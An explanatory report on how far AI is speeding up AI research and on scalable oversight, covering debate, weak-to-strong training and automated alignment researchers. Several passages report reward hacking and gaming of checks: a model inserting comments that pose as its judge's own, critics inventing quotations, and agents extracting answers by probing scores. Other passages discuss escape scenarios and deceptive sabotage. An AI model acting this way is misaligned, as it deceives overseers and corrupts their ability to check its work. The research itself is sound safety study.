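If about 45% of the time goes to things like waiting for experiments to finish, a twelvefold gain in personal productivity during the other 55% would only double the company's pace. Exaggeration probably explains part of the difference too.

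Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, cites critics who consider the public version insufficiently rigorous and attribute the growth to spending on compute. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of that criticism, because it doesn't cover compute for experiments or for running AI agents, and more of either would also raise C in the formula above.

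METR found no clear sign that a shortage of experiment compute, or anything else, would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, also quotes METR's finding that AI had helped mainly by assisting people and less by doing research on its own. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) AI that mostly assists can still benefit from the research taste of the people it works for.

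### What agents finish without help at OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up to the September report of the same name, estimates how often AI agents succeed without human help on tasks given to them by the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

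The rate depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that some work agents appear to have finished contains mistakes that people have to correct. OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned to avoid delegating tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

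Researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model, so for them AI is already a better assistant than the typical engineer.

The growth in agents' work hasn't clearly sped up progress in OpenAI's models. On the company's own index of benchmarks, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for the best models from any company since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, but a 17% difference is small compared with the growth in agents' work. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

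One likely reason is that people still decide what to work on. In August, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote, according to OpenAI. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited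 people with all the ideas they named.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others thought the agents still lacked research taste. People can easily misremember who first had an idea in a long conversation, but the change between two models released about two months apart is consistent with AI just beginning to contribute.

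### Testing AI's research taste

Taste is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which proposals are good until someone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, therefore uses the judgement of human researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and the judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

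At first the researchers hardly agreed. One researcher's preference matched that of a researcher outside their pair 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%.

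AI models had to pick the proposal that the human judge preferred. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, while almost all the others scored close to chance. Fable 5's result seems to be partly due to more reasoning, since it scored only 48% when set to low effort. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is too large to rank the models reliably but smaller than the gap between Fable 5 and the human figure.

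Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was usually wrong about the other 18. Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Some of the gap may therefore come from not following the instructions rather than from a lack of judgement about research.

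The comparison also favored the researchers. They could talk to a colleague before settling on an answer, and the benchmark includes only cases in which they felt sure. It is fairer to say that Fable 5 did worse than confident researchers who had discussed the proposals. Neither side had much chance to think in depth. The schedule gave the researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

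A bigger problem for comparing typical and top ability is that TASTE, like the X-ray experiment with radiologists, uses experienced people's opinions as the right answers. It can therefore identify an AI that has worse taste than a typical professional, but not one that has reached the top human level.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures forecasters cited in their mid-2026 update, suggest that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at choosing research when a measurement can show which choice was better. On TASTE, the same model did no better than guessing. These results are compatible if AI learns taste mainly from work with clear feedback. A company can train a model on thousands of small experiments with measurable results, but it has no comparable measurements for research whose value may take years to emerge.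 Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves by about a tenth because of P-Zero's results.

Choosing between finished proposals is only one part of taste. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of whole projects. Researchers supplied the questions behind their two unpublished papers, and AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer each one. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

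Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. The agents' mistakes are still informative. The agents could come up with good ideas but couldn't tell which ones deserved more of their budget, and that judgment is the most important skill when compute is scarce.

### Why AI may find the easy improvements first

AI agents can make improvements on their own. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small language model that he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. This is not evidence that ten agents, or twenty days, would give ten times the improvement.

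Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may be wrong. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, given enough time, while an AI agent is quick and cheap but can only reach a share λ, those on the lower branches. If people and agents spend x_H and x_A on the search, and find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share still on the tree is

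λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples and doesn't depend on x_A, so more agent effort doesn't reduce it.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them four times as fast as people do for the same money (r_A = 2, r_H = 0.5).

| Money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
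|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 39% |
| 2 | 59% | 63% |
| 4 | 60% | 86% |

Agents start faster, but doubling their budget adds only seven percentage points, and people soon overtake them. It makes sense to spend on agents first and on people once the easy improvements are nearly gone. The model also shows why a short test can be misleading. An agent that achieves as much as a person does in a week may achieve little more in a second week. In March 2026, agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Redwood Research got a similar result on an AI research task that people had already optimized. The agent made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

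In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 77 successive records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted the method. Only four of the recent records involved AI, and the typical AI contribution saved about 1% by making existing steps run more efficiently.

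These examples are from spring 2026 or earlier, and agents can now solve harder problems. In April, Cunningham and Shetty cited mathematics as a field where AI was solving the easiest problems, but by December AI had helped to resolve many of the most-discussed ones. In their model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress that levels off. If new generations arrive quickly and each can solve much harder problems than the last, the bursts merge into steady acceleration.

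Mathematics may be a poor guide to how quickly this will happen in AI research, since its results are much easier to check. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better where trying an idea takes few resources, such as improving the instructions and software around a finished model, than in pretraining, where it can take many resources to test whether a change works at full scale. Their model leaves out AI's help to human researchers, which METR found to be the main source of the speed-up at Anthropic. AI can help researchers find difficult improvements sooner even if it can't find them on its own.

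### When the milestones might arrive

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was 2032. In their update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures forecasters added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Its simplest version assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. One forecaster's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

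The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. If coding was only 1.04 times as fast, the low end of METR's experimental results, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to early 2030. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after adjusting for one unusually strong model, a starting speed-up of 2 leads to an Automated Coder about 15 months after mid-2026.

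Another forecaster gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can and that governments don't slow them down.

The forecasts also predate METR's November assessment, which led many people to expect faster progress. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. Such extrapolations are most convincing for coding, where the data are best. Leading research takes taste, which has few measurements, and those contradict each other. In spring 2026 Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the best experts' taste at the current rate of progress, and put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028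 at just under 30%. But he has also underestimated recent progress. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes a system that would work under human supervision, so the system could meet the goal without being a Superhuman AI Researcher. If people still choose the research directions, their taste will continue to limit how much the company gets from its compute.

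## Supervising AI that is stronger than its supervisor

People can supervise an AI only if they can tell its good work from its bad work. This is fairly easy when the AI is about as good as a typical worker, because an experienced programmer, for example, can read its code and find the mistakes. When it matches the best people in a field, few are qualified to check it, and even they need help or a lot of time. Once it is better than everyone, there may be nobody who can check it. If such an AI wrote a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer could say with confidence whether the code followed the user's instructions or was safe to run.

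Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can judge or train a stronger AI system. It matters for training because companies shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to give more of the kinds they prefer. If the raters make systematic mistakes, the AI can learn to exploit those mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Because these mistakes shape training, they can affect everything the AI does afterwards, whereas a doctor who wrongly overrules a diagnosis harms one patient.

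### Is judging easier than producing?

Most proposals assume that judging work is easier than doing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, thinks the same is often true of research. Buteau's *Lessons from Jan Leike* quotes a 2022 post in which Leike finds it much easier to judge whether an idea is promising than to come up with a good one.

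On some tasks, AI models can also judge solutions more reliably than they can produce them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models that solved 60 to 74% of programming problems and abstract puzzles themselves could tell right solutions from wrong ones 76 to 91% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of judging, because a random guess about whether a solution is right will be correct about half the time, while a random guess at the solution itself will almost never be.

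Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the only way to check is to work it out again, as with the sum of a long column of figures. Checking can even be harder. A programmer can slip an error into a huge program in a minute, and a reviewer might need weeks to find it. Some work, such as a research plan, has no quick test. Leike calls such work "fuzzy tasks", and wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to evaluate it reliably at a superhuman level. Proof checkers solve the problem for formal mathematics, but most fields have no similar tool.

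### Weak-to-strong training

In 2023 nobody had a superhuman language model to practise on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore studied an analogy at OpenAI, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor and a large one in the role of the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

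PGR = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the large model would score 90% after training on correct labels. If the large model scores 75% after training on the supervisor's labels instead, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

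| Task | PGR with simple training | Effect of other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, on topics such as ethics and common sense | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 0.8 when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for small gaps | Better when each model trained a slightly larger one, in a chain |
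| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | The chain made no difference |

A student can outperform the supervisor whose answers it learns from. Burns and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the large model already picked up most of the relevant knowledge in earlier training and only needs the labels to learn which question to answer. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which fits this explanation. But when the student was much more capable than its supervisor and training was long, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues could tell when to stop training because they had the correct answers, which the supervisor of a superhuman AI would lack.

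The third task is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further research. Their analogy could also make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of human-level work, so good answers were already familiar to it, whereas a superhuman AI's training data will include few examples of superhuman work. But that data will include many examples of how people think, so the AI might learn to give the answer its supervisor would believe, even when the supervisor is wrong.

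### What weaker judges gain from a debate

A second approach improves the supervisor's judgement instead. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two equally able AI systems argue for different answers while a weaker judge decides which is right. A judge who could not have found a flaw alone may still recognize it when the opposing system points it out.

Early results from AI debate were impressive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that the judges could not read but the AI debaters could quote. The researchers also tested a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

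| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Persuasive skill seems to help the judge when there is an opponent, at least when both sides can quote from a text.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate without a hidden story to quote from, using mathematics, logic and other tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but little or no better than when they answered alone. These tasks are the better guide to supervising a superhuman AI, which would differ from its supervisors mostly in ability and not in what it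 had been allowed to read.

Elasky and colleagues partly explained the mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic took part. Among the cases it got right, one judge had verified the solution 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate.

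The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. Most of that benefit came from judges accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning.

### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The participants judged pairs of statements on technical subjects they knew little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the subject. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser made no clear difference.

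This is evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but with only two statements to choose from, guessing would give 50%, so the participants went from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. Groups using a weighted vote reached 65.3%, but a supervisor who is wrong about a third of the time still can't be trusted to approve an important decision.

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this procedure, but stronger judges did about 3% worse, probably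 because they could learn from the conflict in a debate.

### When the AI learns from the debate

These experiments used finished models. Training is a much harder test, because the AI has thousands of chances to discover what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.)

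Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It began to insert comments into its solutions that posed as the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of them. The judge's marks kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When the model also had to play a critic trying to refute the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

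(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-percentage-point difference is small. Accuracy staying near its peak is more useful, because a company without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and letting the first model reply in an extra round made up for part of the loss. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies add nothing, but they did not train their models on the judge's decisions. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in subjects without clear answers.

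### How the odds depend on the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision gets harder as the supervised AI becomes stronger than its supervisor. They had AI models play four games in which one side acted as the supervisor and the other tried to defeat it. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, like those used in chess, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

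If the gap is large, a chain of models can divide it into steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated the chance of success when the final AI is 400 points above the first supervisor.

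| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, though it is far higher than the other three figures. Those are close to the score a chess player would expect against an opponent rated 400 points higher, about 9%. All of them fall further as the gap between the AI and its supervisor grows.

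The games differ in which side gains more from extra ability. In debate, stronger judges did better, but judging got no harder when the debaters were stronger. In Backdoor Code, the supervised side gained more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a harmful function that worked. Their working functions were no harder to spot than those written by weaker models.

The percentages are poor estimates of the odds with a real superhuman AI, because the models were playing assigned roles and the calculation assumes that the trends continue beyond the models tested. But even if the true odds are better, the risk adds up, since supervision must keep working over time, as Engels and colleagues point out. If each new generation of AI has a 95% chance of safe supervision, the chance that ten generations in a row are all supervised safely is about 60%.

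### Leike's argument for human-level AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike's proposal is that people only need to build an AI that they can trust and that is about as good at the research as a person. They don't need to align superintelligence themselves, and may not be able to. OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

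Human-level AI could be enough to align superintelligence because software can work fast and in many copies, and people can check its proposals if judging research is easier than doing it. The wiki page *Jan Leike* summarizes a later post in which Leike argues that automated researchers could put thousands of researcher-years into the problem within a few months. But even thousands of copies may not solve it if the solution takes an idea that researchers at this level can't reach.

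In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a higher target: AI that can do alignment research as well as the top human experts. This is still far below superintelligence, so it should be easier to build safely. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, objects that even a human-level alignment researcher would be an AGI, so its developers would have to align an AGI before it could help them. Leike accepts that aligning the automated researcher is a key part of the plan. The plan depends on this being easier than aligning superintelligence because people can still check the researcher's work.

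### What makes alignment research hard to check

According to Carlsmith, whether supervisors can check an AI's research depends on the kind of research. In an empirical study, a researcher might change how a model is trained and measure its behaviour, and others can repeat the experiment. Conceptual research might instead argue that a certain training method will still be safe when AI is far more capable. No experiment can settle that in advance, there is no formal proof to check, and experts disagree about what a good argument looks like. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first and using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual research. Besides checking the result, supervisors can examine how the model was trained and how it behaves in other situations.

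A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that research that makes AI more capable may always be easier to automate than research that makes it safe. The commenter reasons that developers can eventually measure progress in AI's abilities by something objective, such as revenue, and can recover from a failed attempt. Alignment, by contrast, depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure may be permanent.

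### Good enough to help, good enough to mislead

An AI that can write convincing research can also convince people of results that are wrong. Carlsmith treats deliberate deception as a separate and severe danger, because an AI with hidden aims could sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. A company might then release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

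A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 30 of 100 research proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. They accept 27 sound and 14 flawed proposals, so 66% of what they accept is sound. If the flawed proposals become so convincing that reviewers accept 80% of them, the figure falls to 33%, close to the 30% they would get by accepting everything. A better AI should also produce more sound proposals. If 80 of the 100 were sound, 82% of the accepted ones would be, even if reviewers still accepted 80% of the flawed ones. But accepting everything would already give 80%, so the result would depend almost entirely on the AI's own reliability, and the reviewers would have no way to know how reliable it was.

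Some evidence suggests that people are vulnerable to this. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the listener was initially unsure. Falsehoods did worse only when the listener was already confident of the truth. People who supervise a superhuman AI will mostly be unsure. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* also warns that people may become complacent after they hand research over to AI and it seems to go well at first.

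The objection is much weaker where ideas are judged by a measured result, because the AI then has to improve that result and not just the reviewer's opinion. The AI can still cheat to improve it, which was a problem in the first real attempts.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem Burns and colleagues had studied: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, where simple methods had done worst in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

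The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, compared with the 112 hours two people would work in seven eight-hour days. They could also submit as many solutions as they liked and see each score, so the final test partly guided their search. The models they trained were small, and one of the better ideas brought no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. The agents' best method worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another method failed on programming.

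Wen and colleagues had also tried to make cheating difficult, but the agents still cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, ignoring both the weak supervisor and the strong student. People could understand the agents' legitimate ideas, and also these tricks once they found them. Wen and colleagues expect both to become harder to understand if companies keep rewarding only the result.

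In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small models. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour, and rejected any that made the model noticeably less capable. Their best methods closed from 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) to 96% for reward hacking. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

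Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 tries, while the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and improve it. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, so they were competent but not necessarily the best in the field. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. This is somewhat at odds with the TASTE benchmark, on which AI models were worse than confident researchers at choosing between proposals, but an agent that can test 150 methods has less need to choose well.

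The experiment closest to Leike's plan used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated audits. Anthropic's full training of the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audits that measured its success, which probably helped it. The two models were also only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate, so the experiment succeeded at one small step of the many that a long chain would need.

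Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents tried, mostly attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same model. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the monitor that looked for cheating was an AI, and another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so the monitoring may share the agents' blind spots.

All of these problems came with a score. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let AI take on research that has no score, because a weaker supervisor would be enough. But PGR can be calculated only where someone has the correct answers, so agents can't optimize it directly on the fuzzy tasks where people need it most. People would have to design tests that stand in for those tasks, and these may take longer to run. Agents can try 150 methods in two days when each takes half an hour, but some failures may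 appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. Chen and colleagues think alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's abilities, because feedback on abilities is easier to get.

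## What ability beyond the best humans would add

AI becomes harder to supervise as it gets further ahead of people, so it matters how far ahead it could get and what the extra ability would be good for. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the size of that lead in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post he describes as more speculative and confusing than his usual ones.

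### Six tenfold rises in effective compute

Greenblatt starts from the point where AI has fully automated research at an AI company, so that removing all but five or ten of the people working on it would slow progress by less than 5%. He measures further progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, effective compute rises tenfold. His median guess is that the automated researchers would increase effective compute a millionfold in their first year. That is about five years of progress at the earlier pace of about 15-fold a year (15^5 ≈ 760,000).

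A company can use better algorithms to run more copies of an AI, run them faster, or make each copy more capable. Greenblatt picks one plausible mix of these and measures ability in two alternative ways, by rank among human professionals or by standard deviations.

| | At full automation | Each tenfold rise | After six rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | × 3 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | × 1.25 | 200 times |
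| Total labour, in human researchers | 1 million | × 3.75 | 4 billion |
| Ability in most research fields, by rank | 100th best | 20 times higher | Best of a million Earths |
| Ability in most research fields, in SDs | 1 below the best person | + 1.2 | About 6 above the best person |

The figures in the last column are rounded up. Six rises multiply the copies by 729 and the speed by 3.8, which gives 14.6 million copies at 191 times human speed, equivalent to 2.8 billion researchers. In AI research, Greenblatt assumes that the AI starts a little higher, at about 10th best.

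The starting speed of 50 is also based on guesses. Greenblatt multiplies 3 for working around the clock, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for coordinating better and 2 for switching to a cheaper, faster model when that model is good enough, then rounds the result from 60 down to 50.

A company could put all of its progress into ability instead. Greenblatt thinks this would gain only 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per tenfold rise, because many improvements make an AI cheaper or faster without making it smarter.

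### Why rank and SDs diverge above the best person

Moving from 1,000th best to 100th best is a tenfold gain in rank. Nobody can rank higher than first, so Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining more Earths. A tenfold gain beyond the best human means being as good as the best person from ten Earths. The SD scale instead extends the bell curve. In a profession of two million people, the two scales correspond as follows.

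| SDs above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | 317,000th |
| 2 | 45,500th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths |
| 11 | Best of about 3 × 10^21 Earths |

The first SD above the median improves a person's rank about threefold, while the step from 6 to 7 SDs improves it almost 800-fold. After x tenfold rises in effective compute, the share of people who are still better than the AI is roughly

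10^(−ax) on the rank scale, and 10^(−(ax)²) on the SD scale,

where a is a constant that differs between the scales. For someone at about the 93rd percentile, 1.2 SDs and a 20-fold gain in rank are the same thing. For someone 4 SDs above the median, 1.2 SDs is worth a 300-fold gain. By the end of the six rises, one scale puts the AI at the best of a million Earths and the other at the best of three thousand billion billion.

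Greenblatt thinks rank is the better guide near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken longer to get through that part of the range than the SD scale predicts. Above the human range he prefers SDs, citing Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build is three to eight tenfold rises beyond the point where programs first beat the champion, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. But seven rises at 20-fold each already come to 1.3 billion Earths, so the example counts against the rank scale only if the true number of rises is well below seven.

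Greenblatt thinks human variation runs out at about 7 to 9 SDs above the median because a brain has physical limits, in which case no number of imaginary Earths would produce a person at 11. A more intuitive way to picture 6 SDs above the best person is to take the gap between a median professional and the best in the field, and add slightly more than that gap on top of the best.

### Where the 1.2 comes from

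One of Greenblatt's main sources compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams taken by people. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT for college applicants, 1.0 and 1.4 higher on two parts of the GRE for graduate schools, 1.2 higher on the law school test and 1.9 higher on a school calculus exam, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had about 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about 1 SD from one model to the next in programming and mathematics contests, and each model had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before.

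Two other comparisons raise his estimate. First, people whose brains are 1 SD (about 12%) larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold larger brain would be 20 such steps, or 6 SDs of IQ, though other assumptions about how brains compare with AI models reduce this to 3. This extrapolates a weak correlation among normal brains far beyond their range of sizes. Second, during one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat better than the best while its compute grew less than threefold, which implies a gain of about 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Go programs as a whole crossed the human range more slowly.

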